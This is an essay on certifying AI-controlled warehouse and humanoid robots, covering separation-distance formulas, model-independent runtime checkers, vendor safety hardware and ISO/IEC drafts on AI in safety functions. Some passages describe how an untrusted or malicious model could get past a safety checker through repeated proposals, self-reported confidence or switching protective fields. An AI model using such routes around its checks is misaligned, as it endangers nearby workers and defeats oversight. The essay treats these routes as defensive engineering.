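The protective separation distance is the shortest distance allowed between a person and any moving hazardous part of the robot. Hartmann and colleagues report that the formulas for it came from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots, and now stand in Annex L of ISO 10218-2:2025, which is binding for anyone who follows the standard. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives the ISO/TS 15066 formula as

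S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The person approaches at speed v_h. The robot moves at speed v_r, takes time T_r to react and time T_s to stop, and travels a distance S_s while braking. If the system does not measure the person's speed, engineers set v_h to a default walking speed of 1.6 m/s.

Suppose the arm is moving at 1 m/s straight towards someone who is walking towards it. The channel reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.5 seconds.

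| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 m/s × 0.6 s | 0.96 m |
| Arm moves while the channel reacts | 1 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| Arm moves while braking | ½ × 1 m/s × 0.5 s | 0.25 m |
| Total before margins | | 1.31 m |

The last three terms of the formula are margins. Z_d and Z_r cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. C is the distance that "a part of the body can intrude into the sensing field" before the sensor detects it (*Safe physical HRI*, 2019). *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives C for a light curtain as 8(d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size of the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects. A curtain with d = 30 mm would add 128 mm.

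Most of the 1.31 m comes from the person's walking, so a quick stop saves a lot of space. If the example arm slows to 0.25 m/s and brakes at the same rate, it needs only 0.40 m before margins. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives a clearer example, an arm that moves at 5 m/s but reacts in 4 ms and stops in 100 ms. It needs 0.236 m before the margins for intrusion and for the person's position.

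The formula includes no property of the model, such as its weights, its training data or the accuracy of the person detector. It does include the arm's speed, which the model influences, so the engineers have to use the maximum speed that the channel enforces, not the speed the model usually commands. They also have to assume the heaviest carton the arm may lift, because a heavy load lengthens the braking distance. With these two values fixed, new weights don't change the 1.31 m distance.

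The channel also has to allow for how the distance will change. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that the smallest distance during braking may be much shorter than the distance when braking starts. Its controller predicts the smallest distance over the whole stop and limits the robot's motion accordingly. The prediction assumes the person accelerates at a constant rate, and the margin C has to cover the error when they do not.

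### The conditions for ignoring the model

In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out mathematically when a safety argument can leave the model out. They consider a checker that either accepts a proposed action or switches to a certified fallback, such as braking.

A common design, in which a checker tests each proposal separately, fails because many planners propose something else after a refusal. Even if the model is not malicious, repeated attempts can get a dangerous proposal accepted. Suppose that every proposal is dangerous, that the checker wrongly accepts 5% of them, and that its errors are independent. The chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, for ten proposals and 92% for 50.

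The remedy is for the checker to determine the whole set of permitted movements from its own measurements. Safety then depends on the probability that the set contains even one dangerous movement. Wan and colleagues prove that a limit on this probability is both necessary and sufficient for a limit on accepted dangerous proposals that holds for every possible model. A speed limit based on the distance between the robot and a person fits this design, because at a given distance it permits every movement below a certain speed, however many of them the model tries.

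Over a whole run, the probability of a safety violation is at most Γ + Σεₜ + η. Γ is the probability that the true situation ever falls outside the range the checker allows for, for example because the scanner has measured a distance incorrectly. εₜ is the probability that the checker computes the permitted set incorrectly at step t. η is the remaining risk in the design, such as the chance that the brakes are weaker than the engineers calculated. If deterministic code computes the set correctly, every εₜ is zero and the limit is Γ + η. The limit still holds if someone replaces the model partway through the run, even with one designed to do harm.

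This result depends on a no-bypass rule, under which the model has no other route to the motors and none of its outputs can loosen the check. A checker that approves a movement whenever the model reports high confidence gives no protection against a model that always reports high confidence. Ando would attach conditions to each proposal, including an expiry time of perhaps 500 milliseconds so that a stale proposal cannot start a movement. These conditions are sensible precautions in the motion controller, but the safety channel cannot rely on any that the model supplies.

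The proof also assumes a single gate between the model and the motors. The example robot has an arm and a driving base, each with its own drives and probably its own safety controller. Wan and colleagues note that the calculation would have to be redone for several gates on separate channels. An integrator who combines a certified arm with a certified base therefore cannot assume that their separate guarantees cover the combined robot.

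### Filters around current robot models

Researchers have begun to put checks of this kind around vision-language-action models. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, built one that covers the whole arm and anything it is holding, and tested it with the π0.5 model. It uses a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while the robot is clear of obstacles and falls to zero at the boundary of the safe region. In its usual form, such a filter picks the command u closest to the model's command while requiring

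dh/dt ≥ −k h

for a chosen constant k. The smaller h becomes, the more slowly it may shrink, so the arm can approach an obstacle but must slow down as it gets closer.

In a simulated benchmark, the filter raised the collision avoidance rate from 23.1% to 91.2% without retraining the model, and the robot completed more of its tasks. But the robot still collided in almost one case in eleven, and the filter depends on perception data to locate obstacles. The filter could work well as an inner layer that prevents many stops, with a certified channel behind it.

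*X-Safe* (2026) offers probabilistic guarantees against collisions for robot arms, even when someone deliberately commands bad movements. The guarantees hold only for surroundings that barely move, so they don't cover a warehouse aisle with people in it. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) handles moving hazards, but at the start of each run a vision-language model names the hazard and a learned detector locates it. If the model names the wrong object, the filter keeps the arm away from that object instead of the hazard. Such a filter is separate from the model that moves the arm, but its safety still depends on learned components.

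### Evidence that the model cannot interfere

To certify the channel, engineers need more than the hourly failure figures of its parts. Sha lists three properties that they must verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, the simple component runs on time, and it works correctly despite all the faults the engineers have assumed.

On a robot, this means checking everything that the model and the channel share. If both depend on one camera, a dirty lens can cause a bad movement and at the same moment prevent the channel from detecting the person. If they share a power supply, an overload on the AI computer could shut down the safety controller, so the brakes should engage automatically when power fails. If they share memory, a bug in the model's code could overwrite the distance limit. If they share a processor, the model's computation can delay the safety check.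 Sha and colleagues addressed the memory and processor problems in 1995 by giving each subsystem its own address space and giving the safety unit a higher priority.

A model can also bypass the safety function through the safety settings. For example, a robot may use a smaller protective field in narrow aisles. If the navigation software can select that field at any time, a bad model may drive the robot fast through an open area with the small field active. The safety controller should choose the field itself, based on the speed measured by its own sensors. Hartmann and colleagues report that a new section on safety settings in ISO 10218-2:2025 requires checksums and protection against unauthorised changes. Checking file integrity is useful here because engineers have already shown that the approved settings are safe.

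NVIDIA sells a robot computer, IGX Thor, that combines AI processors with a separate safety processor called the Functional Safety Island. NVIDIA says the island has its own inputs and outputs, power and clocks, and is physically isolated from the main processors. One version of the computer's software, Halos OS, also divides the main processors into virtual machines, with Linux for the AI and the QNX operating system for safety-critical functions. A product brief from NVIDIA (2026) describes the chip as compatible with up to SIL 2 for random hardware failures, and the island with up to SIL 3.

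All of this comes from the vendor. CyberGuy's *Humanoid robots just got a workplace safety system* reported in June 2026 that the testing company TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the computer and its software for certification readiness. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* refers customers to current third-party certification documents to find out which configurations are covered. A SIL 3 island would be only the processing part of a safety function. The robot maker still has to connect suitable sensors and brakes to it, program the limits and show that the AI processors cannot bypass it to move the robot.

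### The Mantis certificate

Mantis Robotics' MR-1, a robot arm certified in 2026, can look like an example of certified AI. The company's press release of 24 February 2026, *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849*, announced that the MR-1 was the first high-speed industrial arm without a fence to be certified to these standards. The arm can move at up to 10 m/s, carry 5 kg and reach 900 mm. SGS Fimko, a Finnish testing company, issued the certificate.

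The certificate covers ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. Mantis Robotics counts 47 built-in safety functions, all at PL d, compared with 17 in the most widely used robots. The arm continuously monitors its surroundings for moving objects with "range-based object detection" and adjusts its speed accordingly. The company describes the robot as using "Physical AI" but never states that any of the 47 functions is learned.

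Range-based detection can work without a trained model, because a distance sensor can trigger a slowdown when anything gets too close, whether it is a person or a trolley. The release is therefore not evidence that an assessor has accepted a trained model in a safety function. If anything, it suggests how much a manufacturer can do with sensors that only measure distance. At 10 m/s, the arm travels another 0.10 m for every 10 milliseconds of reaction time, so detection has to be very fast, which is easier if the robot does not have to identify what it has detected.

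The certificate does not cover Part 2 of ISO 10218, so a customer who fits a knife to the arm or uses the arm to move hot metal still has to assess that application.

### Hazards that a distance limit misses

A robot can keep its distance from everyone and still cause an injury. The example robot might place a heavy carton half over the edge of a shelf, where it falls on someone an hour later, or put a leaking container of solvent beside a heater. The scanners would not detect either hazard, because nobody was near the arm.

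*SafeStage* (2026) tests robot models for safety problems before, during and after they handle an object. It counts how often a model completes its task while breaking a safety requirement, which an ordinary success rate would count as a success. It also checks whether the model does better when the instruction states the requirement. Ando argues that existing standards are not enough on their own to deal with hazards that depend on the meaning of a task.

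Defenders of the conventional channel can deal with many of these hazards without trusting the model. A raised lip on the shelf stops cartons sliding off, a load sensor can check that the shelf is carrying the weight before the gripper opens, and the warehouse can keep solvents out of the robot's area. If the robot has to handle hazardous goods, a barcode reader and a hand-written table can block forbidden combinations.

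These measures work only for hazards that someone has thought of, and they are far more practical in a warehouse than in a home. A warehouse robot that moves sealed cartons between fixed shelves might need five or ten such rules, while a household robot would need rules for knives, medicines, hot pans, cleaning products and anything new the owner buys. The case for an untrusted model is therefore strongest for robots that do a few tasks in controlled places, where most industrial robots work.

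### Telling people from cartons

The arm has to reach for cartons but stop for people, and a sensor that only measures distance may not be able to tell them apart. Wan and colleagues have a theorem that applies here. Suppose an action is safe in one situation and dangerous in another, such as moving the gripper quickly towards a carton or towards a crouching worker. Let α be the permitted probability of wrongly allowing it in the dangerous situation and β the probability of wrongly refusing it in the safe one. Let δ measure how well the sensors can distinguish the two situations, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Then

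α + β + δ ≥ 1

If the worker and the carton produce identical sensor readings, δ is 0. A checker that wrongly allows movement towards the worker at most 1% of the time must then refuse at least 99% of harmless movements towards cartons. Better software cannot remove this limit, because the readings contain no information that distinguishes the worker from the carton.

Designers can avoid the problem by making the distinction unnecessary. They might fence off the back of the shelves, make the opening to the conveyor too small for a person, or limit the arm near the shelves to a speed and force that would not injure anyone it touched. These solutions make the robot slower or the workplace less flexible. If the owner wants a fast arm in a space that people can enter freely, the channel needs better information.

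Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid warehouse robot Digit, wants its robots to work close to people. According to McKinsey's interview with the company, *Meet your robotic coworker*, the robot must first recognise that it is facing a human, "not a stone pillar", and then power off parts of itself. OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus* reports that the company had a prototype in its laboratory and was aiming for full commercial availability in early 2027. NVIDIA reports that Agility is building IGX Thor and Halos OS into its human detection system. Neither company has published enough to show which parts of that system are learned, but telling people from pillars in camera images is a typical job for a trained detector.

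If a learned detector decides when the robot may keep moving, it is part of the safety function and its misses can injure people, even if the final decision runs on an isolated processor (a "safety island"). Futurum Group's *How NVIDIA is Building a Critical Safety Layer for Physical AI* lists a "Safety AI Monitor" alongside a decision maker on the safety island in NVIDIA's safety design for external cameras. Isolation can stop other software from corrupting the decision, but if the AI monitor overlooks a worker, the decision maker will act as if the aisle were empty.

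General-purpose models are currently poor candidates for this job. Wang (2026), in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, tested three vision-language models on video clips of robots. The models had to judge whether the robot was clear of people and objects or already touching something, and to warn of collisions before they happened. The best result on either task was a Macro-F1 of 56%, a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms and weights each category equally. An expert human scored 74% on the same clips. Since even the expert was often wrong, video alone is probably a weak basis for the judgement. These scores do not measure how well a dedicated person detector would do, because its task is easier.

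The robot can still safely use a learned detector alongside the channel if the detector can only make it more cautious. On the example robot, a detected person could lower the speed limit even when the scanners register nothing, and a miss would leave the robot no worse protected than it was without the detector. This applies the no-bypass rule, because a detector that can only remove permitted movements cannot create a dangerous one. The detector could help with the crouching worker above or below the scanners' plane, although nobody could claim a performance level for that help.

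The same rule does not allow the arm to continue at full speed just because the detector has identified the object in front of the gripper as a carton. Many of the productivity gains from learned detection come from allowing this. A manufacturer who wants those gains has to include the detector in the safety function and show that its miss rate is low enough. Standards bodies are now drafting rules for such uses.

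### Robots that fall when they lose power

An ordinary robot arm is safe when it has stopped and its brakes are on, and it stays safe without power or software. A walking robot has to keep balancing, so if a safety channel cuts its power mid-step, the robot falls, possibly onto the person the channel was supposed to protect.

Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the fail-passive gap. They built a conventional safety channel around a Unitree G1 humanoid that carried small cubes in a 3 m by 1.5 m cell. A light curtain guarded the open side, and a safety controller sent a stop command to the robot by radio. The detection and decision parts used certified components. They compared the setup with a standard Siemens emergency stop, in which two electrical switches cut the power. The switches have a calculated rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. On the humanoid, balancing software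 has to do the job of the switches, and nobody has established a failure rate for it.

The gap also affects the separation distance. The robot took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to a standstill, because it may have to finish a step first. Adding the other delays, Ding and colleagues calculate a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, in which a person walks 1.76 m. If the radio link uses its full permitted delay of 192 milliseconds, the total is closer to 1.27 seconds and 2.03 m. The separation distance also has to include the robot's own movement and the margins. Braking harder does not necessarily help, since an abrupt stop can make the robot fall.

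The researchers interrupted communication with the robot in 12 trials, and each time it reached a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. The result is encouraging, but 12 trials are far too few to justify a performance level. The researchers also gave the robot an obstacle stop based on its own laser sensor, but left this stop out of the safety argument because they had not established its reliability or independence.

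Agility's partial solution is a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered during the stop and removes power afterwards. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that Digit's motors stay on until it can stop without falling over. Digit also has a safety controller rated PL d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. But that rating does not cover the software that keeps the robot upright while it stops.

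The original simplex architecture used a simple, trusted controller as the backup, so it did not depend on cutting the power. Sha and colleagues used that controller to balance a pendulum that, like a humanoid, would fall without constant control. A humanoid could in principle have a small verified balancing program that takes over from the learned controller. Its task would be much harder than balancing a rod, because it would have to cope with a robot in mid-step, carrying a load, that the learned controller has already brought close to falling. Until someone certifies such a program, a fence or an empty zone wider than the robot's fall is the more dependable protection.

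ISO is working on a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that may fall when they lose power, including two-legged, four-legged and balancing wheeled robots. Carole Franklin, who heads standards development at the US-based Association for Advancing Automation, described the project in a talk reported by ZDNet Korea (2026). ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. Franklin expects publication around May 2028.

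## Admitting models under adapted safety standards

A sensor that only measures distance cannot distinguish a crouching worker from a carton, so a conventional safety channel has to apply the same precautions to both. Another approach would let a trained detector make that distinction inside the safety function. Its supporters want to extend the standards to cover training data, model testing and monitoring, so that assessors can certify learned components much as they certify firmware today.

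*ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025) gives the main reason for admitting models under adapted standards. An engineer who puts AI in a safety function may now have to explain after an accident why they took that risk, but one day engineers may have to explain why they left out AI that would have prevented the accident. Kindermann, who heads functional safety at the German industrial sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, hears from some people that this will never happen. Others think it already has for applications with simpler inputs than a self-driving car's.

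On the example robot, the case for admitting the person detector is that the laser scanners miss people above or below their plane. If the detector is only an extra precaution, nobody has to show how many people it misses, yet workers may come to depend on it. Making it part of the safety function would require someone to set a target for it and test it against that target. The arm could also keep working at full speed when the object beside it is a carton rather than a person.

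### AI in IEC 61508

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above, and makes no recommendation at SIL 1. It grades dynamic reconfiguration, in which software rearranges itself while it runs, the same way. Neither entry rules out a detector with fixed weights.

In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The drafters worked with the team that maintains IEC 61508, according to Egawa and Mariani, and TR 5469 lists both entries as under review for future editions. A technical report sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a robot to it.

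An annex rates the software techniques of IEC 61508 in 19 tables and finds most of them applicable to AI. Black-box testing, failure analysis and configuration management apply directly. Coding standards work for the libraries a model runs on but are "very difficult" to apply to the model itself, and formal verification is hardly possible for a whole AI system. Some of these ratings are generous. For example, the annex accepts MC/DC for the code that describes a model, although it notes that the result is less informative than for ordinary code. MC/DC loses most of its value for a detector whose code runs in full on a single photograph.

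The annex is more helpful on how to specify a person. It points to two standards for protective sensors, IEC 61496 and IEC TS 62998, which break person detection down into measurable requirements. For example, a certain number of pixels or measurement samples must return a value within a stated tolerance. A tester can apply such a requirement to a laser scanner or a neural network without knowing how either works. The requirement does not help much to distinguish a person from a carton, though, because both can produce the same measurements.

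### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 sorts AI by how a system uses it and by how well existing methods can show that it is safe. The usage levels run from A1 to D. The right-hand column applies the definitions to the warehouse robot.

| Usage level | Use of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | A detector that triggers the protective stop |
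| A2 | Inside the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model that warns a technician about a dirty scanner |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model that writes the speed limiter's code |
| B2 | Only in development, for a function that cannot | A language model that writes code for a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A detector that can only make the robot slower |
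| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A model that plans the order of deliveries |

Developers can build and review Class I technology entirely under existing safety standards. For Class II, existing standards cover only part of the work, but developers can find additional methods that reduce the risk enough. For Class III, nobody knows of an adequate set of methods. One component can contain technology of several classes. For example, the C++ libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic are Class I, while the deep learning model that uses them is more likely to be Class II or III.

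At levels A1 to C, developers of Class II technology have to work out suitable requirements, and Class III technology has no known route to acceptance. At level D the class makes no difference, because existing standards already cover the separation between the AI and the safety function. Only level D permits a model to keep learning after the robot goes into use.

A detector belongs to Class II only if someone has found methods that reduce its risk sufficiently. An engineer therefore cannot determine a model's class from its size or architecture, and two assessors who disagree about the methods will also disagree about the class.

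### Classifying the example robot

The speed limiter is hand-written, so it has no AI class and the existing standards apply in full. If a language model had written its code, that model would be at level B1. Read literally, the scheme would then offer no route for a Class III language model, even if engineers had tested the finished limiter completely and proved it correct. The sensible course is to judge the limiter by the evidence about its code, whether a person or a model wrote it.

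The person detector is at level C if it can only slow the arm further than the safety channel requires. In TR 5469, this level includes AI that adds risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the accepted risk. If the arm may keep moving because the detector reports no person, the detector is at level A1. The model weights are the same in both cases, but at A1 the developer has to show that the detector misses people rarely enough for the safety function.

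The movement model is harder to classify. If the safety channel is properly separate, the model cannot change the protective field or delay the brakes, which suggests level D. But one of the report's examples of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, and a model that steers the arm close to people does this. Suppose the protective stop fails once in 10,000 uses. Increasing the number of stops from 10 to 100 a day would shorten the average time between failures from about 1,000 days to about 100.

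A vision-language-action model accepts free-form instructions and images of unfamiliar scenes, and nobody has a set of methods that would show that all its movements are safe. That makes it Class III for now. The integrator can certify the robot around it at level D but has no known way to do so at level C. The integrator's best argument for level D is probably that a channel is designed for the largest number of stops that any movements could cause.

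A learned controller that keeps a humanoid upright during an emergency stop would be at A1. Its developers would first have to find methods good enough to bring it into Class II.

### From data to acceptance criteria

For Class II technology, TR 5469 divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, learning from the data and from human knowledge, and processing inputs into outputs. At each stage, developers choose the properties they want, such as robustness. They break each property into topics, find methods for each topic and set criteria for accepting the results. An overall argument, possibly a safety case, then has to connect these criteria to the level of risk people will accept.

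One worked example is very close to the robot in this account. A driverless vehicle carries materials around a warehouse, and its cameras feed a neural network that estimates the distance to each point in the image. Ordinary code turns this depth image into a 3D view, checks whether anything is too close and, if so, stops the motors. The network is at A1, and the report places it in Class II. The analysis of one property at the output stage, verifiability, looks like this:

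| Question | Work for the developers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the network perform? | Define a correct output and the range of inputs to test | Scores for pixels, images, sequences and whole data sets |
| How does this relate to sensor standards? | Trace the standards' performance requirements to the network | Documents that map one to the other |
| Is the verification itself accurate? | Test combinations of factors and qualify the test tools | Test plans and independently reviewed results |
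| When is it complete? | Decide how much data to use, of what types, and how often to refresh it | Stopping criteria fixed in advance |

The example does not specify how large an error in depth is tolerable, how many images are enough or which performance level the stop achieves. A manufacturer would have to work these out and convince an assessor.

Depth is also a convenient choice because each point in the image has a true distance that another instrument can measure, and the network never has to recognise a person. The example therefore makes a good case for a learned component that does the scanners' job over a wider field of view, but only a weak one for a detector that has to tell people from cartons.

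Another example in TR 5469, a car's camera network, comes closer to that problem. Developers specify the data instead of trying to specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image. They state which objects, weather conditions and places the images must include and how people should label them. In one labelling policy, two people label every image independently and a third also labels a random 10%. This should catch many wrong labels, but it cannot help if none of the images show a crouching worker.

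The hazard analysis is supposed to find such gaps. Test data have to meet four criteria, which a developer could apply to the hazard that the arm strikes someone crouching by a shelf:

- The test data contain people crouching by shelves.
- They cover the reasonable variations, such as dark clothing, poor light and a trolley in the way.
- Each variation has enough images, from varied enough sources.
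- Small changes that should not matter, such as a slightly different camera angle, do not change the detector's answer.

Engineers can recover some of the traceability that a trained model lacks by tracing a hazard to particular images and the detector's results on them, since they cannot trace it to particular weights.

### Stricter methods for more demanding uses

TR 5469 contains a graded list of methods. Machine learning still had no such list in 2018. The list comes mainly from an earlier guideline on machine-learning quality, and each level includes the steps of the levels below it.

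| Aim | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the hazards | Some data for each major risk factor | Data for every pair of relevant factors | A justified coverage rule, such as every group of three factors |
| Avoid skewed data | Check sources and sampling | Compare the data with the expected frequency of each case | Check for unwanted correlations within each case |
| Make the model robust | Test it on data held back from training | Train it on deliberately misleading images | Calculate how far an input can change before the answer does |

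Covering pairs saves a great deal of work. Twenty yes-or-no features have over a million combinations but only 760 pairs of values, and eight well-chosen combinations include every pair. A developer could realistically collect many images of each combination. However, the eight may leave out a worker who is crouching, wearing dark overalls and half hidden by a trolley. Covering every combination of values for any three features would include that worker, which is why the rule for high demands is stricter.

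The report does not match its levels to SILs or performance levels, so a manufacturer who needs PL d still has to argue for one of the report's three levels.

### The drafts of ISO/IEC TS 22440

ISO and IEC are turning this material into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which can set requirements. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. ISO registered the project for Part 1 on 6 May 2024, according to Genorma's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists Part 3 as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Committee drafts can still change substantially.

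Part 1 will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes it as a document to be used with the existing functional safety standards. The example robot's manufacturer would therefore still have to meet ISO 13849 and ISO 10218, along with the new requirements for the detector.

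Riccardo Mariani, a vice-president of NVIDIA, outlined the series in a talk that ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026. It covers risk analysis, assessment of how an AI system can fail, verification and monitoring. Its requirements become stricter as the model becomes more complex and as the system relies on it more for safety. A small depth network that only slows the robot should therefore face lighter requirements than a large network that decides when the arm may keep moving. Mariani sees AI safety as measuring and managing uncertainty. For example, a robot could detect that it has left its operating conditions, restrict its movements when a model is uncertain, or switch to a substitute system.

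Kindermann would ask developers for managed requirements, controlled versions and solid proof that the concept works, even for risk reduction below SIL 1, which some people would regulate only lightly. Kindermann takes this position because some developers have put data into a system and cheered when it behaved nicely.

A joint working group leads the drafting. Its experts come from the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee on functional safety, according to BSI, the British standards body. Some of the companies involved sell products that the new rules would affect. NVIDIA, for example, sells robot computers, the Halos safety platform and support for certification. Mariani also presented a draft of TR 5469 with Egawa in 2022, and the published TR 5469 cites NVIDIA's TensorRT as certified software for converting trained models. If standards allow learned components in safety functions,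 NVIDIA will probably sell more of the computers that run them. Such interests are normal in standards work because manufacturers have much of the expertise, but they are a good reason to want evidence on the methods from people who don't sell the products.

### Additions from cars and aircraft

ISO/PAS 8800, published in late 2024, extends the car industry's safety standards to AI. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that developers use it with ISO 26262 and, for complex sensors such as cameras, with ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but not well enough. According to Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 adds a requirement that developers define the operating conditions and show that the vehicle enforces those limits while it runs. They must also document the quality and origin of the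 training data and show safe behaviour across a representative range of real conditions. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists weaknesses found in operation among the sources of new safety requirements. Under this approach, a warehouse robot certified only for well-lit aisles would have to measure the light and slow down in the dark. If it kept failing to detect people in a new style of jacket, its developers would have to add a requirement that it detect them.

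The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. It expands the conventional V-shaped development process into a W, whose middle part covers preparing the data, training the model and verifying what it has learned. The data must be complete and representative for the stated operating conditions. Developers verify the model again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer. This would be a useful rule for robots too, because a smaller chip may store the weights less precisely than the training computer. EASA's guidance covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, but not systems that act unsupervised. Industry is also writing its own rules. Egawa and Mariani list AS6983, a process standard for developing and approving aeronautical products that contain AI.

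王 (2026) reports in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* that Chinese and US experts are jointly leading a newer project, an international standard with measurable limits for AI in cars. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, gives a limit of one incident per 10,000 hours of automated driving. Developers would divide this among the AI subsystems and driving situations, so three subsystems with equal shares would each get one incident per 30,000 hours. By contrast, a PL d function may fail dangerously at most once in a million hours. A traffic incident is not the same as a failed safety function, but a robot maker still could not simply apply the car limit to a protective stop.

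### Evidence that the methods work

A developer could follow every listed method and still produce a poor detector. TR 5469 warns that even a well-designed data set does not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour, and that the additional methods work better in some applications than in others. Ladkin raised a related problem in *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, when the report was still a draft. Ross Anderson's group at Cambridge had trained networks on the same data in different orders, and the resulting networks behaved differently. Two companies with the same data and paperwork might therefore produce detectors that miss different people.

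New training images that address one hazard may also weaken a model's protection against another. For example, a detector retrained with pictures of crouching workers may miss more people on ladders. Developers therefore need to test the protection against every hazard after each retraining, whereas engineers usually design ordinary software so that they can test each protection separately.

Adding a second detector helps much less if both detectors tend to miss the same people. Suppose two detectors each miss 40 of 10,000 people and the robot stops if either one reports a person. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same person only about once in 62,500 cases. If half of each detector's misses are the same people, both miss 20 in 10,000, half as many as one detector alone. TR 5469 recommends separate teams, training data and labelling rules to make the detectors differ.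 It also reports that images designed to fool one network generally fool others with different architectures, so developers need to show that the detectors fail independently.

Supporters of the adapted standards can reply that the same doubt applies to conventional software. IEC 61508 recommends techniques for each SIL without stating how much any of them reduces the failure rate, and assessors accept firmware on that basis. It would be unfair to require proof of effectiveness only for the methods used on models.

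The reply is partly fair, but the conventional methods have been used for decades. Engineers who follow them also correct every fault they find, whereas a detector may go into service with many of its known misses uncorrected.

A better argument for the supporters to make is that the methods are much easier to test on detectors than on firmware. A good speed limiter may have one bug or none, which is too few to show which technique helped, but a detector may make enough errors to compare techniques. A developer could train one version of a detector on images that cover every pair of risk factors, and another on the same number of images chosen at random. If the random version missed 40 of 10,000 new people and the other missed 20, that would be good evidence for covering pairs, at least for that kind of detector in that kind of warehouse. TS 22440 would be far more convincing if it called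 for comparisons like this as well as records of developers' work.

Such a comparison shows only that one detector is better than another, but a protective stop at PL d also needs an absolute figure. TR 5469 states that testing gives no hard upper limit on a model's error rate. Developers can calculate a limit with a stated level of confidence, but it holds only while the robot's surroundings stay sufficiently similar to the test data.

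## Arguing each system's safety in its own safety case

Some engineers doubt that any fixed list of methods can certify a learned component, because no standards committee can know whether a particular warehouse resembles the images developers used to test a detector. They want the manufacturer to write a safety case arguing why the robot is acceptably safe in the kind of place where it will work, and an assessor to challenge the argument. Makers of safety-critical systems have used such cases for over fifty years, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on having language models review safety cases.

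### The case against a fixed list

Every safety standard rests on an unwritten argument that a system will be safe if its engineers carry out the listed activities. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, point out that an auditor can check every document a standard requires without seeing why those documents show that the system is safe. This does little harm while the standard's assumptions hold. One assumption is that safety functions are fairly simple, like a light barrier that shuts down a machine. Telling a crouching worker from a carton is not simple, so the argument may fail, and the auditor can't examine it for flaws because it isn't written down.

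A list for AI would also have to match methods to safety levels. SIL 4 allows one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of common classifiers at between one in 10 and one in 1,000, even after developers apply many good practices. The default for a robot's protective stop is only SIL 2, but the spread in error rates is a problem at any level. If error rates differ by a factor of 100 between tasks despite good practice, an assessor can learn very little about the detector under review from a record of good practice.

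The dangers also depend on the place. A mobile robot that swerves around people has to predict how they will move, and its engineers may have thought only of pedestrians and forklifts. In an open yard with cyclists, the robot may swerve into someone's path. A robot that finds workers with an infrared camera can do so only if their body heat shows through their clothes, so the site may have to restrict what people wear. In a cold store, where everyone wears an insulated suit, the method may be useless. A standard can require engineers to identify their assumptions, but only someone who knows the sensor and the site can say what those assumptions are and whether they hold.

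### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of claims (statements that could turn out false), evidence such as test results, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. Here is a small invented fragment for the example robot's person detector.

| Part | Content | A question for the assessor to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The detector protects people near the arm in the certified aisles | What does "protects" mean? |
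| More exact claim | It misses at most 1 in 1,000 people within 4 m of the arm | Why is 1 in 1,000 low enough? |
| Argument | This is true if it is true of people who are standing, crouching or partly hidden | What about someone lying on the floor? |
| Claim about one group | It misses at most 1 in 1,000 crouching people | Does this include dark clothing? |
| Evidence | It missed 3 people in 6,000 new images of crouching workers | How many different workers do the images show? |
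| Assumption | The test camera was at the same height as the robot's | Who measured it? |

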